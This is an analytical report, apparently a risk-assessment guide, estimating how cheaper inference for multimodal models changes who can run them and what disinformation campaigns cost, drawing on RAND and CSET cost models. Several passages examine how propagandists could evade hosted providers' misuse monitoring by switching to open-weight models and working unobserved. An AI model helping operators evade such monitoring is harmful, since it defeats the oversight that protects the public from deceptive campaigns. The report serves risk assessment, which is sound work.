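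### From operations to hours

Dividing the number of operations by a processor's speed gives the shortest time a job could take. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has a theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed the sparse model would finish the captioning job in 12 minutes.

Real jobs take much longer. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese summary of the launch post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives speeds measured on one H200. The newer model produced about 330 tokens a second for a single request and about 2,660 in total across 64 simultaneous requests. Writing the 20 million tokens in the 100,000 captions would take about 17 hours at the lower speed and just over two hours at the higher one, not counting the time to read the photographs. The rule of thumb implies that even at the higher speed the processor does only about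 2 per cent of the arithmetic it theoretically could.

Much of the gap comes from fetching parameters. With a single request, the processor fetches only the experts chosen for that token. If 64 tokens each chose eight of the 256 experts at random, they would together use about 222 of them, so the processor would have to fetch nearly the whole layer. Each expert would then process only two or three tokens, while each block of a dense model would process all 64. Li and colleagues also warn that fetching experts can make a sparse model slower than one would expect from its operation count.

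Speed also depends on the software. The simplest program for a mixture-of-experts layer runs the experts one after another, which leaves much of the processor idle. The largest encoder built by Zhang and colleagues took 319 milliseconds to process 16 images this way, and 83 milliseconds after they rewrote the program to run the experts together. On batches of 128 images, the improved version was about as fast as a dense encoder with the same 1.1 billion active parameters, as the rule predicts. By the same rule, a dense encoder with 1.9 billion parameters should have taken about 70 per cent longer than the dense 1.1-billion-parameter encoder, but it took only 29 per cent longer.

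The rule can also underestimate savings. According to The Decoder, the Qwen team measured its 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as 3.5 to 7 times faster than the earlier Qwen3-235B on very long inputs. Active parameters fell only from 22 billion to 17 billion, which would account for a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, and the more efficient form of attention is a likely source.

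The vision encoder is one of at least two things an assessor should add to the basic estimate, because it has its own parameters. An encoder with 1.1 billion active parameters that processed 1,000 pieces per photograph would add 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to the captioning job. That is almost a third of the sparse model's total but less than 3 per cent of the large dense model's, so the encoder makes up a larger share of the computation when the language model is cheaper to run.

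The other is reasoning, the text that many recent models write to work through a problem before they answer. Qwen4-35B-A3B has four settings for it, including "off", and oaoage gives "high" as the default in one widely used program. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each 200-token caption, it would write six times as many tokens, and the two-hour job would take more than 12 hours. The same model can therefore cost two people very different amounts to run. The estimate also excludes electricity, idle time, failed attempts and checking the captions.

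### Other ways to cut the cost

Quantisation mainly saves memory. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut the memory needed to a quarter. It also speeds up text generation, because the processor has less data to fetch for each token. In practice the memory saving is slightly smaller, since many quantised versions keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. Unsloth's 4-bit versions of Qwen4-35B-A3B need 20.5 to 24.7 GB for their parameters, whereas 35 billion parameters at exactly 4 bits each would need 17.5 GB.

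The loss of quality from quantisation can be small. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, tested quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on images and found that they usually differed no more than repeated runs of the same version did, though it noted a slight loss of precision. Quantising a vision-language model is harder than quantising a text model because rounding affects image tokens and text tokens differently. An assessor should therefore look for test results on images, not just on text.

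Wang and colleagues combine quantisation with low-rank approximation, which replaces a large grid of parameters with two thinner ones. A grid with m rows and n columns has mn parameters, while its two replacements together have r(m + n), where r is a number the engineer chooses. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and an r of 1,024, this halves the number of parameters. A smaller r removes more parameters but discards more of what the model learned. Wang and colleagues use test data to find the parts that can be removed with the least effect, and report that the model stays accurate.

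The 4.7-fold gain in writing speed mentioned earlier was over an uncompressed model. The gain over a model compressed with an earlier method was only 2.3-fold. The whole job would also speed up by less than the writing does. If writing took 60 per cent of the time for each photograph, making it 4.7 times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.9 times as fast.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The two rules of thumb then apply to the student, so a dense student with 4 billion parameters needs about a ninth of the computing and memory of a dense teacher with 35 billion. But the student has to be trained first, and Li and colleagues estimate that training a model takes about three times as many operations as running it on the same text. Suppose the teacher captions 100,000 photographs and the student trains on those captions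 once. The student would then have to write about 150,000 captions in the teacher's place to save as much computing as those two steps used.

A student model also tends to have the same gaps as its teacher. The captions in *Theia*, which Giano and colleagues made for this kind of training, mentioned less than half of what human labellers had marked in the pictures. They rarely described disasters that weren't there, which Giano and colleagues consider more important because a student can learn more safely from an incomplete caption than from a false one. A model trained on these captions might still overlook the same details.

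Dropping redundant image tokens mainly reduces the computation needed to process the input. Large areas of sky or wall produce many nearly identical tokens, and software can merge or discard some of them before they reach the language model. In the captioning example, removing half of the 1,000 input tokens would reduce the total per photograph, including output, from 1,200 tokens to 700 and save about 42 per cent of the operations. The model would still need the same memory for its parameters and generate 200 tokens, so the time would probably fall by less than 42 per cent. Small details, such as a street sign that shows where someone took the photograph, are most at risk of being lost. A method that works well on simple captions may do badly on documents or maps.

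The saving is more direct for image generators, because the computing they need falls roughly in proportion to the number of denoising steps. The saving reported for *IB-Flow*, mentioned earlier, is about what you would expect from cutting 50 or 100 steps to two. Many methods for cutting steps are a form of distillation, in which a fast generator learns to reproduce in one or two steps what a slower one does in dozens. The fast generator usually keeps all its parameters, so it needs as much memory as before. It also has fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so its pictures can lose fine detail, or those made from the same request can look more alike. To measure any loss of quality, an assessor can give the fast and slow versions the same harmless requests and compare both the individual pictures and the variety among them.

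## Finding out who can now run such models at scale

Lower running costs bring in new users only when a model can now run on hardware they own or can afford to rent. This usually depends on memory, for both sparse and dense models. Speed also matters, because a computer that can write one caption may still take months to write 100,000.

### What runs where

The table below lists open-weight models that take both images and text as input. The last column uses the memory rule to estimate the memory needed for each model's weights at 4 bits per parameter, excluding the extra memory a model needs while it runs.

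| Hardware | Models that fit | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, LFM3 | About 1 GB for LFM3 |
| Laptop with 16 GB of memory | Gemma 4 12B | 6 GB |
| Gaming graphics card | Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer | 15 to 16 GB |
| Rented server | Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), Inkling | 199 GB and 488 GB |
| Cluster of servers | Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB |

LFM3 is a family of models with about 2 billion parameters each. Its developer, Liquid AI, tested the design on two phones and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer, according to *Introducing LFM3* (2026).

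Google's Gemma 4 family covers three of the thresholds. Google released the phone models in April 2026, together with models of 26 and 31 billion parameters for computers with dedicated graphics processors. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that a 12-billion-parameter version followed in June and performs close to the 26-billion one on standard tests. People with an ordinary 16 GB laptop and no graphics card could then run a model at that level, which they previously could not. An assessor should look for this kind of change in who can run a given level of model.

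Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a dense model with 30 billion parameters that handles text, images and more than 100 languages, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026). It runs on a Mac or PC with one consumer graphics processor. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reports that Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

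Almost no one can run the largest open models at home. According to the investor Tunguz, Inkling, a multimodal model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. An H200 processor has 141 GB of memory, and a typical server holds eight of them. At 4 bits per parameter, Inkling would fit on one such server, but Kimi K3 would not.

Enthusiasts sometimes run such models on less hardware. In November 2025, Willison (2025) described a developer running Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model with a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The model generated about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, the 20 million tokens of captions in the earlier example would take 15 days, compared with about two hours for a much smaller model on one H200.

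Open image generators tend to be much smaller than the leading language models, so a gaming card is more likely to be able to run them. Alibaba's Z-Image Turbo has 6 billion parameters and runs on consumer hardware with 16 GB of memory, according to the website Aigazine. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [klein] comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which by the memory rule would need 8 and 18 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

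### How far home computers trail the best models

A model that fits on a gaming card is less useful if it is years behind the best ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the delay. It first worked out the largest model that each generation of Nvidia's top gaming card could hold:

> memory needed = parameters + record of the text so far + overhead

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored in about 4 bits each, needed 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a GB). That just fits on an RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time, could hold about 40 billion parameters.

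Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models of any kind and another to the scores of the best open models that could run on a graphics card. The second line lagged the first by an average of 6.3 months on a combined index of many tests, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. LM Arena is the only one of these measures based on readers' preferences, which may be more relevant to persuasive text than results on a science exam.

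Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The estimate also assumes a fairly short text of about 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and the record of that text would take up about 15 GiB of memory instead of 6.6 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 could hold only about 25 billion parameters. A model writing short captions wouldn't reach this limit unless it reasoned at length before each one.

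Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that anyone will probably be able to use the capabilities of the best models, without restrictions, within a year. It also called models that run on a personal computer "accessible for billions of people", but this overstates access to models that need a top gaming graphics card, which few people own.

A later estimate from Epoch AI covers open models of any size. It found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's own index of general capability. Epoch measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the best model's. Epoch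 had previously found a gap of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

The true gap could be larger than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot practise for, and companies with closed models sometimes hold back their most capable ones. The four-month figure is also a poor guide to what home users can run, since the highest-scoring open model in the data, Kimi K2.6, belongs to the same family as the trillion-parameter model that needed two Mac Studios.

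Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 graphics card would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If so, home users would get models this capable later than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implies, because GLM 5.2 came after closed models of similar ability. The forecast is one practitioner's guess and covers only GLM 5.2.

### Pictures are a separate question

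Epoch AI's estimates use general or text-based tests, so they don't apply directly to captions or generated photographs. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single number, because that hides which abilities the open models lack.

The few figures for image tasks are similar or somewhat worse for open models. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind closed ones at reasoning about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. That was a long lag, because the best score on the test had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

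Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives models about 20 photographs of each of 50 flats and asks for floor plans. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranks just above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, and below GPT-5.5, from April. That suggests Kimi K3 is three to four months behind OpenAI's models. Both tests mainly measure spatial reasoning, though, which matters far less than plausible wording when someone writes a false caption for a flood photograph. Neither test shows how well a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card would do.

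Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates image generators with Elo scores, based on people's choices between pairs of pictures. In September 2026 the best closed generator was rated 1195 and the best open one, Qwen-Image-2.1, was rated 1035. Under the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the closed model's picture about 72 per cent of the time. Closed generators had passed 1035 in November 2025, ten months before Qwen-Image-2.1 was released.

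Z-Image Turbo, the model that runs in 16 GB, has a rating of 941. Closed generators reached that level in April 2025, eight months before it came out. It rates 264 points above Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open generator from 2023, which implies that people would prefer its pictures about 82 per cent of the time. Home users can therefore make much better pictures than in 2023, though closed products remain ahead. However, the ratings measure which picture people like better, and an ugly, badly lit picture can make a more believable fake news photograph than an attractive one.

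### Whether a past campaign would fit on a home computer

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) worked out how much computing power a harmful campaign would need. Puri, who works at the American policy research organisation RAND, concentrated on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first examined model size. He collected the scores of more than 5,000 open language models on six tests, including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and averaged each model's scores. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size shrank roughly tenfold in a year. The best model on the list scored 52 per cent, so 35 per cent was a middling standard even then.

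The trend is real, but the tenfold figure has limitations. The scores came from a public leaderboard that closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the year in question ended well before the study appeared in January 2026. The tests used only text. Hobbyists uploading many small variants of the same model could also lower the measure, even if the smallest model to pass stayed the same size. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests without making them more useful.

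In the second part, Puri took the scale and duration of several campaigns from past cases. He measured how much computing a single graphics processor used to generate text, pictures or speech, then calculated how much each campaign would need.

| Past case | Simulated scale | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Twitter accounts during the Brexit debate | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
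| Voice-cloning fraud | One spoken reply in a live call | 1 to 2 seconds |
| DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |

Since nobody knows the exact settings a campaign would use, Puri ran the calculation many times with different model sizes, lengths and durations. He then widened each range tenfold in both directions to allow for extra work, such as background research, and for more efficient software.

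Most of the estimated ranges were within what a single V100, an older data-centre processor, or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri says someone could buy them second-hand on eBay for thousands of dollars. He concludes that nearly all the campaigns would run easily on consumer-grade hardware, and argues that rules based on large amounts of computing would therefore miss them.

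The two rules of thumb support this for the Twitter case. Writing 100,000 posts of 100 tokens with a dense model of 30 billion parameters takes 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, not counting the text the model reads. The sparse model needed slightly more than that to caption 100,000 photographs, which took a couple of hours on one H200.

The most important caveat, which Puri accepts, is that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns, though he cites experiments in which people struggled to recognise pictures and speech from small models as fake. The calculation covers only the cost of generating the material, not the cost of the accounts needed to post it, and it doesn't estimate whether anyone would believe it.

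The simulated Twitter campaign contains no images, so it tests language models rather than multimodal ones. The figure for fake images appears to come from DeepNude's more than 95,000 downloads in its first week. Those downloads went to many people, so they don't show that any one person wanted to make 100,000 images.

The result also weakens the argument that cheaper models matter. Puri's measurements included Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, and the V100 dates from 2017. If that equipment can already produce as many posts as the Brexit accounts did, a new model that needs a tenth of the computing would save operators some electricity and time but enable few new people to run such campaigns. It would matter more for much larger campaigns, for video, or for someone with only a phone. For other operators, better writing from small models matters more, so the first part of the study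 is more relevant to access than the second.

### What still keeps people out

A shortage of memory chips raised the prices of phones and computers in 2026. This affects running AI models more than most other uses of a computer, because memory usually limits which models a computer can run. If the price of a $2,500 graphics card rose 30 per cent to $3,250, a commercial contractor could absorb the increase more easily than an individual.

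The shortage slows the spread of suitable hardware but does not reverse the wider trend. People who already own a good enough computer can download better models for free. For a new buyer, halving the memory needed for a given quality would more than offset a 30 per cent rise in the price of memory. The shortage would matter most to people who end up just short of the memory a model needs, such as someone who buys an 8 GB laptop because the 16 GB one has become too expensive.

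Running a model also takes some skill, although less as time passes. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* that people could download Muse Glimmer from Hugging Face when Meta released it, but popular programs for running models at home did not yet support it. Early users therefore needed to know how to set it up themselves. Once such programs support a model, using it takes little more than installing an application. Processing thousands of photographs unattended is harder, because someone has to automate the work and deal with failures. An assessor should judge the skill required separately for a person who wants ten captions and a group that wants 10,000.

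Hardware is a longer-lasting obstacle for the largest open models. Publishing the weights of Kimi K3 lets a university, company or state agency run the model unobserved, but most individuals lack the hardware and would have to use it through a hosting company, much like any other hosted model.

### Cheap access without open weights

People who can't run a model themselves can still benefit from falling prices. According to Epoch AI's review of 2025, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unequally across tasks. Puri gives the example of GPT-4, which cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023. The later GPT-4.1 cost roughly a fifteenth as much, does about as well on many tests and also handles images. In *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, Stewart summarised a report that found prices falling faster for AI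 than for any other transformative technology in history.

Competition from open models probably helps lower prices, since any company with suitable servers can offer them. Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with 304 billion parameters, at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. Few people could run it at home, because the download is 167 GB, but almost anyone could pay to use it. But open models aren't always much cheaper. In Tunguz's comparison, which assumes nine tokens read for each one written, the median leading open model cost only about 15 per cent less than the closed GPT-5.2.

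Prices may not keep falling at this rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI calls the analysis behind these figures informal, but a shortage on that scale could make hosted models more expensive even as each answer takes less computation.

For pictures, the cheapest good option is a closed product. Artificial Analysis lists Meta's Muse Image at $10 per 1,000 pictures, with a rating of 1112, higher than any open generator on the list. Z-Image Turbo costs $5 per 1,000 through a hosting company, but people like its pictures less. The five volunteers in the Heron example could therefore buy 50,000 Muse Image pictures a month with their $500, without owning a graphics card, as long as Meta's safeguards allow their requests.

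## Estimating what computing contributes to the cost of a campaign

Someone still has to look at the 50,000 pictures that $500 would buy. At ten seconds each, the five volunteers would spend about 139 hours in total deciding which ones to keep. If people's time costs a campaign much more than computing does, a cheaper model saves little money unless it also reduces the hours people work.

According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will produce material for state-backed campaigns, making content by hand was slow and expensive before language models, and the need for large budgets and many staff held operations back. Computing is a small obstacle by comparison, since Puri found that nearly all the campaigns he simulated would run on consumer-grade hardware.

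### Writing posts or reviewing drafts

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of paying people to write short social media posts with the cost of paying them to review a language model's drafts. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Both figures come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

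When staff review drafts instead, they approve each one, perhaps after a light edit, or reject it. This is cheaper than writing if:

> (w/(αL) + c) ÷ p < w/L

Here α is how many times faster a person can request and review a draft than write a post, c is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. With values from the middle of Musser's ranges, a writer paid $5.47 an hour produces 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 36 cents. Requesting and reviewing a draft is six times as fast, so it costs 6 cents in labor, and computing adds 1 cent. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 14 cents.

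Because c is so small, using the model's drafts saves money roughly whenever α is greater than 1/p. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Musser co-wrote, had already given a version of this rule. If a person can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the model saves money as long as more than one draft in five is usable.

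Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of the inputs. On average, drafts became cheaper than human writing once 25 per cent of them were usable, with a 95 per cent range of 12 to 51 per cent. The largest saving was about 70 per cent of the cost of producing content. With three-quarters of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few campaigns are that large. By Musser's estimate, only three countries had more than ten million posts in the data on state-linked accounts that Twitter released for 2018 to 2021, though the data was incomplete.

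Almost all of the saving is in wages. Ten million usable posts would take 13.3 million drafts, which would cost $133,000 at 1 cent each. Free computing would therefore add only $133,000 to the $3 million saving. Musser varied one input at a time and found that computing cost had little effect on any of the main results. The break-even share depended mostly on α, one of the least certain inputs. Its range of 2 to 10 comes from studies of programmers using AI assistants, and nobody has measured it for propagandists.

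### How an open model weakens monitoring

Musser assumed that each time a hosted model's provider detected misuse, a worker would need between half an hour and two hours to get round the ban, which would cost the propagandist $6.84 on average. If each of the 13.3 million drafts had a 0.1 per cent chance of detection, the provider would catch the campaign about 13,000 times, and getting round the bans would cost roughly $91,000. The chance of detection would have to be about 4 per cent per draft to cancel out the whole saving.

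Those figures are based on the assumption that the propagandist's only alternative is to hire writers. Suppose there is also an open-weight model that produces usable drafts 70 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the hosted one. A propagandist trying to save money would spend no more on evading the provider than it would cost to switch to the open model, a limit Musser puts at $740,000 for ten million posts.

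That figure seems too high. Switching would mean producing and reviewing about 950,000 extra drafts, which would cost roughly $95,000 at about 10 cents a draft, the average of Musser's ranges. Elsewhere Musser gives a limit of under $250,000 for an open model that performs 90 per cent as well as the hosted one, which fits the lower figure better. Even at $740,000, switching to an open model would avoid about three-quarters of the cost that monitoring could impose. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, Musser's plain-language summary, suggests that a 1 per cent chance of detection might be enough to make propagandists move to open models, in which case monitoring would change which model they use but not stop the campaign.

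### Which inputs have changed since 2023

The price of computing is the input that has changed most. Musser assumed that generating a post of about 40 tokens cost between $0.0006 and $0.024. At DeepSeek-V4-Flash's price of $0.27 per million output tokens, it costs about $0.00001, not counting the prompt. That is less than a fiftieth of Musser's lowest figure, but it changes the results little because they depended little on the price of computing.

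Open models have also become easier to adopt. Musser assumed that a propagandist would spend $600 adapting one, and would recover that money after about 130,000 posts if each draft written with a hosted model had a 0.1 per cent chance of being detected. Someone who already owns a suitable computer can now download a capable model for free, so a much smaller campaign could benefit. The share of a model's posts that are usable matters more here than its general ability. If the best open and hosted models both write short posts well enough 95 per cent of the time, monitoring hosted models can add almost nothing to a campaign's costs, even if the open model is months behind on harder tasks.

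The usable share has probably risen for fluent writing, but refusals reduce it. In *InfoOps Bench*, many of the safer models were safer because they avoided political content altogether. A hosted model that refuses nearly every request has a usable share close to zero, even if its price falls. An assessor therefore needs a separate estimate of the usable share for each model and kind of output.

Musser's wage figures are old and almost entirely Russian. Higher wages would make model-written drafts more attractive, because reviewing a draft takes less labour than writing one. The calculation also leaves out improvements in quality, such as fewer of the language mistakes that reveal a foreign author.

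### The cost of one usable item

For most assessments, a simpler formula is enough:

> cost per usable item = (generation + review) ÷ usable share

Dividing by the usable share adds the cost of rejected drafts to the cost of the ones people keep. The table uses invented figures. In each row, review costs $0.10 a draft and half the drafts are usable.

| Item | Generation per draft | Cost per usable item | Cost after a tenfold fall in generation cost | Saving |
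|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | $0.002 | $0.204 | $0.2004 | 1.8% |
| Picture | $0.01 | $0.22 | $0.202 | 8% |
| Video | $0.50 | $1.20 | $0.30 | 75% |

A fall in the price of generation can't save more than generation's share of the cost of a draft, which is about 2 per cent for the caption and 83 per cent for the video. The saving on video also depends on the cost of review. If checking each video took long enough to cost $1, the same tenfold fall in the price of generation would save only 30 per cent.

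With $500, a contractor could produce 2,451 usable captions before the price of computing fell and 2,495 after. At the original price, raising the usable share from half to three-quarters would increase output far more, to 3,676 captions, and halving the cost of review instead would increase it to 4,808.

The volunteers in the Heron example are unpaid, so review takes their time but none of their budget. If half the drafts are usable, they would need 20,000 drafts to get 10,000 captions. The drafts would cost $40 of their $500 at $0.002 each, and reviewing them would take 83 hours at 15 seconds each. A lower price could not explain why Heron raised the group's output from 8,000 captions to 10,000, but better drafts or faster review could.

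### Using a model to review the drafts

Cheaper inference can reduce the cost of reviewing content as well as generating it. A vision-language model can check whether a picture matches its caption or contains an obvious mistake, which saves some of the labour that makes up most of the cost.

Suppose a contractor has 1,000 drafts, half of them usable, and pays $0.002 to have a model check each one. The model passes 450 of the 500 usable drafts and 100 of the 500 unusable ones, so people review only 550. Generating the drafts costs $2, the automatic checks cost another $2, and human review costs $55. The total is $59 for 450 usable items, or about 13 cents each, compared with 20.4 cents when people review everything.

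Without any human review, the cost would fall to $4, or less than a cent per usable item, but 100 of the 550 published items would be faulty. How much labour a campaign can save therefore depends on how many mistakes it can tolerate. Musser notes that full automation may be good enough if the aim is only to distract people. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that fully automated production is already feasible.

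Commercial screening of videos gives some idea of the possible saving. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content, compared human reviewers with AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The reviewers had to decide, for example, whether a video featured drugs or alcohol.

| Reviewer | Cost for 1,500 videos | F1 score |
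|---|---|---|
| People | $974 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite (hosted) | $28 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | $25 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (open-weight) | $459 | 0.86 |

The cheapest hosted models cut the cost by about 97 per cent, with some loss of accuracy. The open model cut it by only about half. Levi and colleagues ran that model themselves on an A100 processor, and they suggest that it lacked the efficient software that large providers use. Computing was the main expense here, so cheaper inference could make review by an open model, which no provider can monitor, much more attractive. The models also did worse in languages other than English. For example, all of them classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related.

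Newer open models can do narrow visual checks well. For *MDMR-Bench* (2026), five people answered 5,924 yes-or-no questions about generated pictures. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B matched the majority answer 80 per cent of the time, and three hosted models did so about 85 per cent. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 between expert labels and those of Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

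Models are less reliable on matters of taste or interpretation. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and models judged which of two images gave stronger evidence of a value, or whether the two were about the same. The majority verdicts of the people and the models showed little agreement (kappa = 0.15). Most people saw no clear difference in 30 of the 60 pairs, but most models did so in only 5. People found the task hard too, agreeing with one another just 54 per cent of the time. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) found that models could rank generated pictures much as people do but were worse at identifying exactly what was wrong with them. A model might therefore be able to tell whether a picture shows a flooded street but not whether Hungarian readers would find it convincing.

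### Whether models see well enough to review pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 hosted models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about images. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects.

The 73 per cent is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that earlier models got wrong. Individual people, who saw only the original version of each question, got 91 per cent right. But the visual questions were the easiest for people and the hardest for models, so the overall scores overstate how suited models are to reviewing pictures.

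Cheaper models did much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, got 69 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries at each. On visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 90 per cent of the time and Flash-Lite 4 per cent. Reviewing a draft needs one correct answer rather than sixteen, so this measure exaggerates the problem, but a contractor who chooses a model for its low price may still get a poor reviewer.

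Spending more on computing wouldn't help much with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision. Adding a second model as a check might not help much either, because models from different companies often failed the same questions. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes.

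Kelly and colleagues tested no open-weight models, so their results can't show how well a home user's model would review pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests visual ability more generally, reports less favourable results. It contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6 per cent of them correctly within three tries.

The effect of such mistakes depends on the item. Miscounting the people in a genuine flood photograph hardly matters if the deception lies in the caption, but an unnoticed sixth finger could ruin a generated portrait. An assessor can have people and a model review the same harmless drafts, count how many good ones the model rejects and how many bad ones it passes, and put the results into the formula. The baseline should include hosted models, which could already review drafts cheaply in 2025. A new open model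 may add little to that baseline except letting a campaign review material without a hosting company seeing it.

### Costs that cheaper computing doesn't reduce

A campaign has to pay for accounts as well as content, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. Opening accounts is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of prices for fake account verifications, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices starting at 8 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study behind the index, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". Even so, 8 cents is 40 times the invented cost of generating a caption. Keeping accounts active and believable probably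 costs more than opening them.

Reaching an audience also costs money, whether a campaign buys advertising, builds a following or recruits people. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) examines campaigns in which real people post messages that AI has written for them. Generating thousands of messages costs almost nothing, but recruiting the people makes such a campaign more expensive than a fully automated one.

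Keeping accounts from being removed is a further expense, because a campaign must replace the accounts it loses and may lose their followers. Musser expects the difficulty of hiding large networks to limit even states, however cheap their content becomes. Campaigns also need people who can plan them and who understand the audience's politics.

An assessor can estimate the effect on a whole campaign by multiplying the saving on content by content's share of the budget. If content takes up 30 per cent of the budget, switching from human writers to reviewed drafts would cut the total by 21 per cent, using Musser's largest saving of 70 per cent. A later tenfold fall in the price of generating captions would save 1.8 per cent of what the campaign then spends on content, or about 0.2 per cent of its remaining budget.

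## Testing the argument that the capability already exists

If a tenfold fall in the price of captions saves a campaign 0.2 per cent of its budget, a sceptic may conclude that cheaper models change nothing important. The sceptic can also argue, more generally, that people can already make whatever the new model makes.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a sparse or compressed model that is as good as an older dense one can write the same captions and no others. The dense model's weights are already public and nobody can recall them, so withholding the newer model takes nothing away from a person who wants to deceive. People without suitable hardware can use hosted products, which make convincing fakes on request, and people without access to either can edit pictures by hand. On this view, releasing the newer model adds no risk, and restricting it would only inconvenience honest users.

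An assessor can test the argument that the capability already exists by comparing a new model with older open models, hosted products and manual editing. The argument may hold for only some of these comparisons, or for captions but not for pictures.

### Older dense open models

The argument that the capability already exists depends largely on whether the older model is as good as the new one. For ordinary captions, the evidence supports the argument. In the *Theia* comparison, a small dense model captioned photographs almost as well as a sparse one that needs far more memory. Once people can download the small model, publishing the sparse one adds little for captioning except on rare scenes, and it adds nothing for someone whose laptop can't hold it.

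The assessor should compare the new model with the best older one that the actor could run, which may not be the best one ever published. If someone compressed the very large open model Kimi K3 enough to fit on a gaming graphics card without losing much quality, home users would gain a model that they couldn't run before, even though its weights were already public.

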